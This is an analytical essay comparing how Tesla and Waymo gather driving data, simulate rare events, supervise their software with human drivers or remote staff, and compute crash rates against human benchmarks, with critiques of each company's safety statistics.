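Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the remaining steps. Waymo generates a better way to handle the situation, such as slowing down earlier, and trains the driving software on it. It tests the new version in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the problem has gone. The release then goes through the readiness review. Waymo calls this its outer learning loop, because it starts on real roads. In a separate inner loop, the software drives in simulation and the Critic rewards or penalizes its actions.

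Waymo builds the driving software, the Critic and the simulator from the same large model, which it adapts to each task and then compresses into smaller versions. The Critic is therefore less independent than Waymo suggests when it argues that without a good Critic, the driving software would be "grading its own homework". If the shared model has never learned that a cable lying across the road may be live, the car may drive over the cable, the Critic may rate this as good driving, and the simulator may never produce a dangerous cable. Engineers and the reports from riders and communities are useful partly because they are independent of that model.

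Everything in this account comes from Waymo, and it describes the process as Waymo designed it. Nine former employees might tell it differently.

### Simulated traffic that reacts

Recorded drives are awkward for testing a new version of the software because it won't do exactly what the old one did. Suppose that in a recorded drive, a van cut in front of the car, the car braked hard, and the driver behind had to swerve. The new version detects the van earlier and slows down gently. In a plain replay, the driver behind still swerves at the same instant, even though they no longer need to.

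A closed-loop simulation solves this by letting the other traffic react. When the car slows gently, the simulated driver behind it slows down too. Engineers can then follow the new version's choices to the end, which they can't do in shadow mode or with a replay.

The method can also turn one event into thousands or tens of thousands of variations, according to Dolgov. The van could pull in front of the car half a second later, or in the rain, or with a motorcycle next to it. Waymo can also simulate scenes that its cars have never encountered. When it introduced a new generative simulator in February 2026, the company wrote that its software masters complex scenarios "long before it encounters them on public roads", as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026).

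All of this depends on the simulator being realistic. According to Dolgov, simulated sensors have to produce what real ones would, simulated people have to behave like real people, and events have to occur as often as they would in reality. If the simulator produces a strange crash involving two cyclists and a tow truck, engineers need to know whether that would happen every month or once in a thousand years before they can decide how much to change because of it. Waymo needs the simulator most for the rarest events, but it is least trustworthy for those because there are few real cases to check it against.

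Tesla has a simulator of this kind too. It trains a network on the same fleet data with the inputs and outputs swapped. The network takes the scene so far and the car's next action, and generates what all eight cameras would see. Bad driving is as useful as good driving for training this network. Elluswamy showed a six-minute generated drive, and another in which Tesla had made a neighboring car cut across the road while everything else moved as before. Simulation may once have helped Waymo make up for its small fleet, but Tesla can now also add simulated driving to its larger store of real driving.

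### An event that occurs once in 100 million miles

Waymo's example of an extremely rare scene is a vehicle on fire on the road ahead, with enough clear space for the car to drive past it. The car should probably turn around or take another route, even though nothing is in its way. Suppose that a car meets such a fire once in 100 million miles. (The figure is invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any event that rare.)

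Tesla's owners drove about a billion miles with FSD in the first 50 days of 2026, according to Teslarati, or about 20 million a day. If a car encounters a fire once every 100 million miles, the fleet would encounter one every five days on average.

Waymo's fleet had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, as Chowdhry (2026) reported in *Waymo*, and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo. That is 100.6 million miles in 181 days, or about 0.56 million a day, which is close to the "more than 4 million miles a week" reported in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026). At that rate, the fleet would encounter a fire about every 180 days.

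Tesla's mileage rate has risen since the start of the year. In *«Вояджер-1» почти за 50 лет пролетел расстояние, которое владельцы Tesla ежегодно проезжают*, Jin (2026) put it at about 13.7 billion miles a year in July, or 37.5 million a day.

| | Tesla, early 2026 | Tesla, July 2026 | Waymo, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles a day | 20 million | 37.5 million | 0.56 million |
| Average wait for the event | 5 days | 2.7 days | 180 days |
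| Expected encounters a year | 73 | 137 | 2 |
| Chance of a year with none | practically zero | practically zero | 13% |

The last row assumes that the events are independent, so the chance of encountering none is e^(−n), where n is the expected number. For Waymo, e^(−2.03) is about 0.13. Even over all its driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo would be expected to encounter fewer than three of these fires, with a 7% chance of encountering none.

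These figures overstate Tesla's advantage for anything that happens mainly in cities. In the European dossier, Tesla counted nearly 2 billion FSD miles in 2025, of which a little over 700 million were off the highway. If that share of about 35% still holds, 7 million of Tesla's 20 million daily miles are off the highway, and its advantage over Waymo for a typical city hazard is about thirteen to one instead of thirty-six to one.

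These estimates are too favorable to Waymo for anything that depends on location. Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles account for 89% of its driverless miles up to June 2026, and none of the three gets regular snow. The estimated wait of 180 days is therefore far too short for a hazard that occurs only on icy roads.

### From an encounter to a lesson

An encounter is only the first step of the feedback loop. When a car running FSD comes up to the fire, one driver might see the smoke from half a mile away and take the next exit. The software never gets close enough to make a mistake, and the intervention looks like a change of plan. Another driver might let the car pass the flames in its lane at normal speed. This is dangerous, but nobody brakes or takes the wheel, so a trigger based on either action will not save the clip. Tesla would need a small network that detects fires,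 and someone at Tesla would have to anticipate the need for it.

If a Waymo passes the same fire, Waymo should have a log of it. The Critic then has to flag driving that was smooth and legal, and it might not do so if nothing in its training connects fire with danger. The rider is a good backup in this case, because nearly all passengers would mention that their taxi had driven past a burning truck.

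At 20 million miles a day, Tesla could miss thirty-five of every thirty-six encounters and still learn from as many as Waymo would if Waymo missed none. But that volume may not make up for the misses, because they aren't random. A set of triggers that misses one smooth drive past a fire will probably miss the next seventy for the same reason, so Tesla may catch nearly every case of some kinds of failure and none of others.

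Once Tesla knows to look for fires, it can add a trigger for them, though it can't recover clips that its cars never saved. At one fire every five days, it would have about six clips within a month. Waymo could search its old logs again with a better Critic, if it has kept them, and would find two or three cases. So Tesla is well placed to study dangers it has already identified, while Waymo's more thorough logs help most with dangers it hasn't yet identified.

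Engineers then need to find out why the car drove past, but one large network has no separate planning program to inspect. Elluswamy says they can have the same network produce other outputs, such as a 3D picture of the scene or an explanation in words. If the car parks too close to another car, and the 3D picture shows that car farther away than it was, they have a likely cause. These outputs are useful, but only the steering and acceleration outputs control the car, and the network could describe the fire correctly while steering on some other basis.

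Waymo also uses large networks, but it makes them produce an explicit list of objects and road features along the way. A separate program checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. Waymo argues that a system without such intermediate steps is a black box. Waymo has a commercial reason to criticize a competitor, but the steps do give its engineers more places to look for the cause of an error.

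Elluswamy says that the car's best reactions emerge only from many real examples. In one of the clips, a car ahead spun out, hit the barrier and bounced back into the Tesla's lane. The Tesla began to brake before the other car reached the barrier, while that car was still moving out of the way. Dolgov says that a simulator can turn one example into thousands. If Dolgov is right, Waymo's two fires a year may be nearly as good as Tesla's 73. But the variations depend on how the simulator models fires, whereas 73 real fires would include some that nobody had imagined.

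Real encounters are even more useful for checking a fix. Suppose the old software mishandled half of these fires and the new version mishandles only a tenth. Tesla would see the difference within a few months, if it records the fires reliably. Waymo would meet two in a year, far too few to detect the improvement, so it has to rely on its simulator.

### Tesla's variety and Waymo's records

Tesla's best evidence for the value of varied training data comes from China. Elluswamy said that the first version Tesla released there had been trained on no Chinese data. In the clips from the talk, it reversed a long way along a narrow mountain road until an oncoming car could get past. If software can do that without any local examples, it must have learned something general about driving. But Tesla chose the clips, and a few successes don't show how often Chinese drivers had to take over.

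Tesla can't directly sort its fleet's miles by conditions such as weather and time of day, so it knows less about their variety than one might expect. It can still request clips of rain at night, but without a count of the miles driven in those conditions, it can't easily tell whether a lack of clips means that such driving goes well or that there has been little of it.

Waymo gets more information from each mile than Tesla does. Its cars carry lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and radar, which measures speed and works through fog and heavy rain. If a Waymo car nearly hits a pedestrian, the log contains a measurement of how close it came, while Tesla has to estimate the distance from video. Tesla has become good at reconstructing scenes this way, but when glare blinds a camera, it also spoils the video needed to reconstruct what the camera missed. Waymo's sensors also detect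 very slight contact. In 41% of the crashes it reports to the federal government, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile an hour.

Waymo's mileage shows that a system with lidar and radar can work, but it doesn't prove Waymo's claim that cameras alone aren't enough for safe driverless service at scale. The extra sensors are also a disadvantage for learning. Tesla can collect data from so many cars because it sells them with inexpensive cameras.

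Waymo also has a complete record of what happens after its software acts. If a Waymo edges too far into an intersection, the log shows whether other drivers stopped, honked or went around, and how the car recovered. In a Tesla, an attentive owner would have braked before the car got that far. Careful human drivers seldom get into such positions, so a network that mostly imitates them has few examples of how to recover. Waymo wrote that no amount of simulation, manual driving or testing with a driver on board can replace the experience of driving without one. It calls the attempt to turn driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit".

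But when an owner brakes, Tesla also gets a demonstration of what a person would have done at that moment, which Waymo lacks. Waymo has to generate the better behavior itself and hope that the Critic scores it as better. Tesla's version of the event is probably more useful for a mistake that any driver can see and correct, while Waymo's is more useful for finding out what the software would have done next.

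Tesla's robotaxis have also begun to supply driverless experience. Kothari reported 10 million miles for them, a distance Waymo's fleet covers in about 18 days.

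## What a human supervisor prevents and what he hides

A driver who brakes in time may prevent a crash, but then nobody finds out whether the software would have braked too. Tesla's safety record with FSD (Supervised) therefore depends on both the software and the people watching it, and their effects are hard to separate.

Call a mistake dangerous if it would lead to a crash unless somebody stepped in. Then:

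Crashes per mile = dangerous mistakes per mile × share of them the driver misses

Two invented versions of the software show the problem.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mistakes | One per 10,000 miles | One per million miles |
| Share the driver misses | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Crashes with a supervisor | One per 10 million miles | One per 10 million miles |
| Crashes without one | One per 10,000 miles | One per million miles |

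Versions A and B have the same crash record, but without a driver, A would crash a hundred times as often as B. Crash counts alone can't reveal this difference, however far the fleet drives.

Under this formula, if Tesla makes dangerous mistakes ten times rarer but drivers relax and miss ten times as large a share of them, the crash rate stays the same. The benefit of each software improvement therefore depends on how fast drivers' attention falls.

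Careful drivers also hide more than careless ones, because they often brake before the software has had time to respond.

### Why drivers stop watching

In Google's 2012 trial, some volunteers stopped watching the road within weeks. If the software makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles, a driver who covers 20 miles a day, about the average for an FSD subscription, will see one every 500 days. The driver can look at a phone on the other 499 days without anything bad happening.

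Steering also helps people pay attention, because drivers use their eyes to guide their hands. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes how automation breaks this link. It cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which people drove less steadily around an obstacle after taking over from automatic steering. In *Mind the road*, a simulator experiment from 2025, people responded to hazards slightly more slowly as a partially automated drive went on, but not when they drove by hand.

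A Munich study provides more direct evidence about city driving. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people drive a 25-minute urban commute in a simulator five times. An automated system steered, braked and accelerated, and a monitor warned anyone who looked away for more than 5 seconds at a stretch, or for a total of 10 seconds in any 30. For 22 participants, the system handled everything until the last drive. Five times per drive, the system alerted the other 23 that it couldn't continue and gave them four seconds to take over.

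Near the end of the fifth drive, the system failed without warning in both groups. It ignored a low speed limit sign and kept driving toward a construction barricade, which was 5.8 seconds past the sign at 30 km/h. Of the 22 people who had never seen the system reach a limit, 19 reacted only after passing the sign or not at all. Eight of them came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two participants hit the barricade. Nkusi and colleagues concluded that people intervene better if they have already experienced the system's limits.

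With only 22 participants, two crashes are compatible with a true crash rate from about 1% to 29%. Most participants were young men, and they drove in a simulator, where they couldn't get hurt. The difference between the groups is also less clear than it looks, because the group that would encounter the limits already trusted the system less before its first drive. But the monitor followed current European standards and still didn't prevent the two crashes. Participants looked away from the road about 20% of the time in every session, and their individual glances away seemed to get longer in the group without limits.

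Drivers who notice a problem still need time to deal with it. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using various driver assistance systems on real roads. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the shortest time to collision after the system switched off was lower than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. A driver who notices a mistake one second before a crash will therefore often be too late to prevent it.

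### The Autopilot investigation

The largest public study of failed supervision concerns Autopilot, Tesla's older highway system. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety agency, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021. It did so because Teslas on Autopilot had repeatedly hit stationary emergency vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2024).

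NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and excluded about half, for example because it had too little data or another driver was at fault. The remaining 467 included 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). In 211 of the 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports on 109 crashes in which investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible. It had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it had been visible for at least ten. In 82% of the 135 crashes where investigators could check the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. The drivers had nonetheless met Autopilot's requirements for staying engaged.

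Autopilot's design also discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. When a driver made a small steering correction, Autopilot resisted it and then switched its own steering off. The other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed steering automatically.

The investigation is good evidence of how supervision fails, since a driver who had ten seconds to see a fire truck and didn't brake was almost certainly not watching. But we can't use it to estimate what share of mistakes drivers miss, because NHTSA collected crashes and not successful interventions. The findings apply to FSD only by analogy, because NHTSA put the 75 crashes involving FSD Beta in a separate category.

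In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2.03 million cars with Autopilot in the United States. The remedy was a software update. According to Teslarati, it added checks on drivers who used automatic steering away from limited-access highways or near traffic lights and stop signs, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the cars had received the update by January 2026.

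It is less clear that the update worked. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into the recall. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of updated cars, and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Twenty crashes don't prove much, since even a good remedy wouldn't prevent every crash. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports a more worrying test, in which NHTSA found that, with the cabin camera covered, there was no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

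### The Florida verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV with two people standing next to it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

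Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the case was still pending in August 2026. Several outside groups filed briefs for Tesla in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued that the law shouldn't require carmakers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla says that a pretrial agreement limits the total to $172 million even if the verdict stands. The plaintiffs disagree, according to Michigan Public (2025).

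Tesla maintains that the driver is responsible for supervising the car. The jury evidently thought that a company that relies on supervisors shares the blame when they fail in predictable ways. If the appeals court agrees, other companies that rely on human supervisors will have more reason to find out how well those people supervise.

### How Tesla monitors drivers now

When a driver using Tesla's FSD (Supervised) seems inattentive, the car first prompts them to look at the road or hold the wheel. It then alerts them to take over immediately, and slows to a stop if they don't. Five violations can lead to suspension from FSD, according to EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025).

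As evidence that drivers are attentive, Tesla reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes between October 6 and December 5, 2025 came just after a warning. The share was 2.8% on ordinary roads and 2.2% on highways. For 0.6% of the lane changes, the car had specifically asked the driver to look at the road.

These figures count warnings, not lapses of attention. A driver can miss a cyclist during a glance away too short to trigger a warning, or while looking straight ahead and thinking about work. Tesla also sets when the monitor issues a warning, so it could improve the figures by making the monitor more lenient.

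On December 4, 2025, the day before the study period ended, an owner asked whether version 14.2.1 allowed longer phone use while driving. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Texting while driving is illegal in 49 states, and Tesla's Model Y manual tells drivers not to use their phones with Autopilot on, according to Fortune (2025). If the monitor allows texting in light traffic, drivers who text then will count as attentive.

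NHTSA had already objected to a feature that recommended FSD to drivers who seemed drowsy. Topka (2025), who heads the agency's defects office, warned Tesla in a message that the feature could encourage drivers to rely on the software too much. Topka also asked about Tesla's public statement that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

Tesla's other evidence has similar problems. On highways, the monitor detected 0.44 signs of fatigue per thousand miles with FSD, against 1.34 when people drove by hand. Driving with FSD may be less tiring, but people choose when to switch it on, and those trips may differ from the rest. Tesla also tracked drivers' eyes during 28,307 lane changes in Europe. Before moving right, 91.8% of those using FSD had made at least one relevant check, against 81.4% of those driving by hand. However, these drivers were trained operators in Tesla's engineering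 vehicles, and a glance at the car's central screen counted as a check. Tesla says untrained drivers on demonstration drives gave consistent results.

Some drivers get past the monitor. NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). The videos don't measure how common this is.

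Tesla could measure supervision more directly by looking at mistakes that were harmless only by luck. Suppose FSD starts to run a red light 100 times when no other car is near, and the driver brakes 70 times. That suggests drivers miss up to 30% of such mistakes. The true figure might be lower, since some drivers may have noticed the light but let the car go because the road was empty. Even so, this method would estimate the missed share better than a count of warnings.

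### What an intervention can mean

An intervention may have prevented a crash, but it may also reflect the driver's taste or be an error by the driver. Counting interventions would be enough to measure the software if drivers caught every software mistake and never took over for any other reason.

Many takeovers have little to do with danger. Wang and Zhou kept only 6,206 of their 16,446 cases for their main analysis. They excluded the rest because the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop for something the system couldn't handle, such as a red light, or because it was unclear what was happening.

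Drivers also take over when the car doesn't drive as they would. Wang and Zhou modeled how people braked after a takeover, then applied the model to the seconds before it. They compared how fast the gap was closing, relative to its size, with the rate the model predicted for a human driver. For every 0.01 per second above the predicted rate, such as closing 0.4 meters per second faster at a distance of 40 meters, the odds that the system would disengage in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20%. This measure improved their predictions only slightly, so it explains a small part of why people take over.

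An intervention can also cause a crash. In 111 of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA analyzed, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering without realizing it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In Texas, a Model 3 hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board found the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot.

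Counting all interventions can be misleading. Suppose drivers using one version of the software intervene 1,000 times in a month, and 20 of those interventions prevent crashes. The next version makes half as many dangerous mistakes, which removes 10 interventions, but Tesla also admits new customers, who take over another 100 times because they dislike how the car merges. The total rises to 1,090, although the software has become much safer.

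### Simulating what would have happened

To tell these cases apart, engineers can simulate what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. They start from the point in the recording just before the driver acted, put the software back in control and let the simulated traffic react for a few seconds. Waymo does this when a specialist takes over and counts the simulated crashes in its estimate of collision risk.

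Suppose a driver brakes hard because a cyclist is drifting toward the lane, and the scene is then simulated without the driver's intervention. If the simulated car hits the cyclist, the driver probably prevented a crash. If it slows down by itself and leaves plenty of room, the driver was being cautious or wanted to leave even more room. If the software would have handled the cyclist well but the driver's braking nearly caused a rear-end collision, the intervention was an error.

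The simulation becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs. Wang and Zhou tested their braking model on 822 takeovers in which one car continued to follow another. When the model had to predict how the car in front would move, its typical error in the gap between the cars was 0.39 meters over one second and 1.84 meters over five. With the front car's actual movements, the five-second error fell to 1.34 meters. An error of 1.8 meters matters if the simulated cars end up one meter apart, but not if the gap is 20 meters. One car following another is also about the easiest case to predict. A pedestrian is harder because he might stop, run or step back when he sees the car coming.

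Interventions are hardest to interpret when the driver is careful. If a driver takes over five seconds before a possible crash, engineers have to simulate five seconds of driving, compared with less than one second if the driver takes over at the last moment.

The recording may also be wrong. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 dangerous takeovers in which the car was closing in rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of them, the vehicle was visible on video, but the recorded signals lacked it, included it late or didn't match the video. In a simulation built from those signals, the car could drive through the missing vehicle without a crash being recorded. Engineers can reduce this problem by checking the video, or the lidar data if they have it.

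Engineers should probably run each simulation many times, varying how the people nearby react. If 30 of 100 runs end in a crash, they can count the intervention as 0.3 of a prevented crash instead of having to choose yes or no. They would still need to check the simulated reactions against real behavior, or the 0.3 would look more precise than it is.

### Waymo's remote staff

When a Waymo can't interpret a scene, such as a street half blocked by a moving van, it can request help from remote staff. They view the scene through the car's cameras and might tell it that the lane is closed or suggest a way around, but the car still drives itself. By Hubbard's count, Waymo's cars in California stopped and needed help about once every 200 miles.

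Remote staff respond to specific requests instead of watching hundreds of uneventful miles, so boredom is less of a problem. The car can usually wait for their answer. But they join in the middle of a situation and may misread it.

A Tesla driver can catch a mistake that the software hasn't detected. Waymo's remote staff generally can't, because the car has to request help first. A car that misidentifies a construction zone as open road may drive in without requesting help. Remote staff also can't brake for a child who runs into the street.

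Waymo's remote workers hide much less of the software's behavior than a supervising driver does. If a remote worker chooses the way around a van, Waymo doesn't learn what the car would have chosen. But when a cyclist swerves in front of the car, the log records the software's own response and the result. Requests for help are also easier to interpret than interventions, because the software makes them and they don't depend on a driver's taste. Waymo could still lower the number by making its cars request help less often, so the count is useful only alongside a record of what the cars did when they didn't ask.

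## Comparing crash rates fairly

Tesla and Waymo both advertise that their cars crash less often than human drivers. Each claim compares two rates, each calculated by dividing a number of crashes by a number of miles. An error in any of these four numbers can make an ordinary system look very safe.

Suppose a company claims that its software crashes once every 2 million miles and people crash once every million. Before we accept that the software is twice as safe, we should check that:

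- Both counts use the same definition of a crash. If one includes only crashes that fire an airbag and the other includes dented bumpers, the comparison is worthless.
- The miles come from similar roads, because freeways have far fewer crashes per mile than city streets.
- The cars are about the same age, and the data cover the same years.
- Both counts are about equally complete. According to NHTSA estimates that Waymo cites, the police never hear about 60% of property damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes.
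- There are enough miles that luck can't explain the difference.

For driver assistance, even a comparison that passed all these checks would still measure the software and its supervisor together.

### Tesla's headline figures

Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the North American safety figures Tesla published in February 2026.

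| Group | Major collisions | Miles | Miles per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD (Supervised) | 830 | 4.4 billion | 5.30 million |
| Teslas driven by hand, with active safety | over 16,000 | 35 billion | 2.18 million |
| Teslas driven by hand, without active safety | 250 | 214 million | 0.86 million |
| US average | nearly 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 0.66 million |

By these figures, drivers using FSD go 8 times as far between major collisions as the average American driver, but only 2.4 times as far as people manually driving modern Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

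The comparison with the US average fails the first check. Tesla counts one of its own crashes as major if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. For the average, it uses federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed, and in many towed cars the airbags didn't deploy. The same federal data include a category for airbag crashes, so Tesla could have compared airbag crashes in both groups.

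Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides. Tesla's advantage fell from ten times to about three times. Two other researchers checked the calculation and agreed. The calculation concerns an earlier claim, first made by Tesla's finance chief in July 2025, that combined FSD with Autopilot. Tesla removed Autopilot from its figures in November 2025, but in May 2026 it was still comparing airbag crashes with crashes in which a vehicle was towed.

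If the mismatch inflates the February figures by the same factor, the advantage over the average driver falls from 8 times to about 2.4 times. This is only a rough guess, and it would also mean that manually driven Teslas crash about as often as the average American car, which would be odd because they are so much newer.

Vehicle age also skews the comparison. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, and newer cars of nearly every brand have safety features that prevent crashes. In Tesla's own table, an old Tesla without active safety goes 1.3 times as far between collisions as the average car, a modern Tesla goes 2.5 times as far as the old one, and a modern Tesla using FSD goes 2.4 times as far as one without it. A Tesla using FSD therefore goes about 8 times as far as the average car, but at most the last factor, 2.4, could be an effect of FSD. In *New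 Tesla FSD safety data* (2025), Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, made the same point about an earlier version of the figures and argued that a buyer deciding whether to use FSD should compare it with the same car driven by hand.

### Missing crashes and easy miles

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the software was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. The Standing General Order, the federal rule on crash reports, uses thirty seconds. Suppose a car running FSD swerves toward a ditch, the driver takes over and loses control, and the car hits a tree eight seconds after the takeover. Tesla wouldn't count that crash against FSD and would presumably count it as manual driving.

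The effect is probably modest. When the drivers in Wang and Zhou's study braked, the danger peaked on average after just over a second, so a five-second window should include most crashes that follow a sudden takeover. But only Tesla can check this, and it could easily publish the count for both windows.

Tesla also collects its crash data automatically over the car's own connection, and a violent enough crash can destroy the equipment that sends the report. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had never received data. Missing reports make Tesla's cars look too safe compared with the US average, which comes from police reports. They distort the comparison between FSD and manual driving less, because a manually driven Tesla can lose its connection too.

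A worse problem with that comparison is that drivers choose when to use FSD. According to research cited by Reuters, drivers often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic. Koopman notes that sun glare can make FSD switch off and also makes driving by hand more dangerous.

An invented example shows how far this can distort the result. A group of owners drives 80 million easy miles, with one crash per 5 million miles, and 20 million hard miles, with one crash per million miles. FSD has no effect on safety. The owners use it for 50 million of the easy miles and drive the rest themselves.

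With FSD, they have 10 crashes in 50 million miles, or one per 5 million. Driving by hand, they have 6 crashes on the remaining easy miles and 20 on the hard ones, or one per 1.9 million. FSD prevented no crashes, but it looks 2.6 times as safe as driving by hand, which is slightly better than the advantage Tesla reports.

We don't know whether Tesla's owners behave like this. But the example assumes only that hard miles are five times as dangerous as easy ones and that drivers can tell them apart, neither of which is extreme.

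### Tesla's best evidence

Tesla's filing for European regulators is much more careful than its advertising. It compares FSD with manually driven Teslas on four types of road, using North American data from January to October 2025. Tesla spent several months auditing the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. The filing gives crash counts, miles and confidence intervals, so outsiders can check the arithmetic.

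| Major collisions per million miles | FSD | By hand, with active safety | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Arterial roads (main through roads) | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Urban collectors (busy streets in towns) | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Local access (mostly residential streets) | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |

All four differences are too large to be due to chance. Separating the miles by road class also removes a bias, since highways account for 63% of FSD miles but 46% of miles driven by hand. FSD's crash rate is 61% lower if we ignore road class, but 48% lower if we apply its rates to the mix of roads that people drive by hand. About a fifth of the apparent reduction therefore came from the difference in road mix.

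The filing covers 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion FSD miles. Tesla's public total for 2025 is 4.25 billion, or about 3.5 billion for ten months at an even pace, so the filing leaves out well over a billion miles. Most of those probably come from older cars, because the filing includes only cars with Hardware 4, the newer onboard computer that Tesla wants to use in Europe. The filing's total for all FSD driving to date, 6.5 billion miles, is consistent with Tesla's yearly figures, which reach that total at about the end of October 2025.

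Leaving out the older cars doesn't seem to have made FSD look safer. The cars in the filing had one major collision per 5.0 million miles, and the February figures, which must include many older cars, give one per 5.3 million. But leaving them out does distort the comparison with manual driving, because the manual-driving group includes Teslas with older hardware.

One of Tesla's other studies avoids this. It compares lane changes only in Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD, so both groups have similar cars and owners. On highways, there were 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes with FSD, against 528 in 106 million by hand. That is a 99% reduction, but the same filing shows minor highway collisions falling by only about half overall, so it is hard to believe that the software caused it. More likely, people make the awkward lane changes themselves or take over when one starts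 to go wrong.

Tesla can't adjust for conditions such as weather and traffic, so it describes its results as associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". Tesla is honest here about the main weakness, and its advertising would be better if it included this caveat.

Koopman concluded from the earlier report that FSD might or might not be more dangerous on than off. The filing makes "more dangerous" less likely, because a harmful effect would stay hidden only if drivers using FSD avoided a lot of risk within each class of road. But FSD could still have little effect on major collisions. Tesla has shown that people who supervise FSD where and when they choose have about half as many major collisions as people driving Teslas by hand on similar roads.

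Tesla could settle much of this with an experiment. It could give a free year of FSD to a random 100,000 buyers, withhold the offer from another 100,000, and count every crash in both groups, whether FSD or a person was driving. Suppose each car covers 12,000 miles and the first group uses FSD for a third of them. If FSD halves the crash rate, that group would have about 510 major collisions and the other about 610, a difference that would rarely occur by chance.

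### Waymo's comparison

Waymo's crash rate is easier to compare fairly because nobody in the car chooses when to switch the software on. The company's newest data cover the 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
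| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The crash definitions for Waymo and human drivers match fairly well. Waymo takes its crashes from its reports to NHTSA, compares its airbag crashes with those of human drivers, and counts them regardless of fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data on human drivers leave them out too. So if a Waymo brakes suddenly and makes two other cars collide, the crash isn't counted.

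Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers on surface streets in the same cities, and adjusts the human rate for where its cars drive. Suppose people have 8 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in each. The city's average is 5, but if Waymo does 80% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 6.8. Without this adjustment, a company could make its cars look safer by moving them to quieter streets.

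Waymo also raises the injury benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. The correction is reasonable, but it uses a national estimate that may not suit each city. Without it, the benchmark falls to about 2.56 and Waymo's rate is still 74% lower. Waymo doesn't correct the other two benchmarks, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfair to Waymo.

In September 2026, Waymo wrote that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. This claim is too confident. The figure is an estimated 1,024 injury crashes minus about 183 actual ones, and without the correction for unreported crashes, the difference would be about 510.

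Waymo's comparison is less fair on vehicle age, because its cars are also newer than the average car and the benchmark includes passenger vehicles of all ages. This matters less to a rider, who gets the new car along with the software, than to someone judging the software alone.

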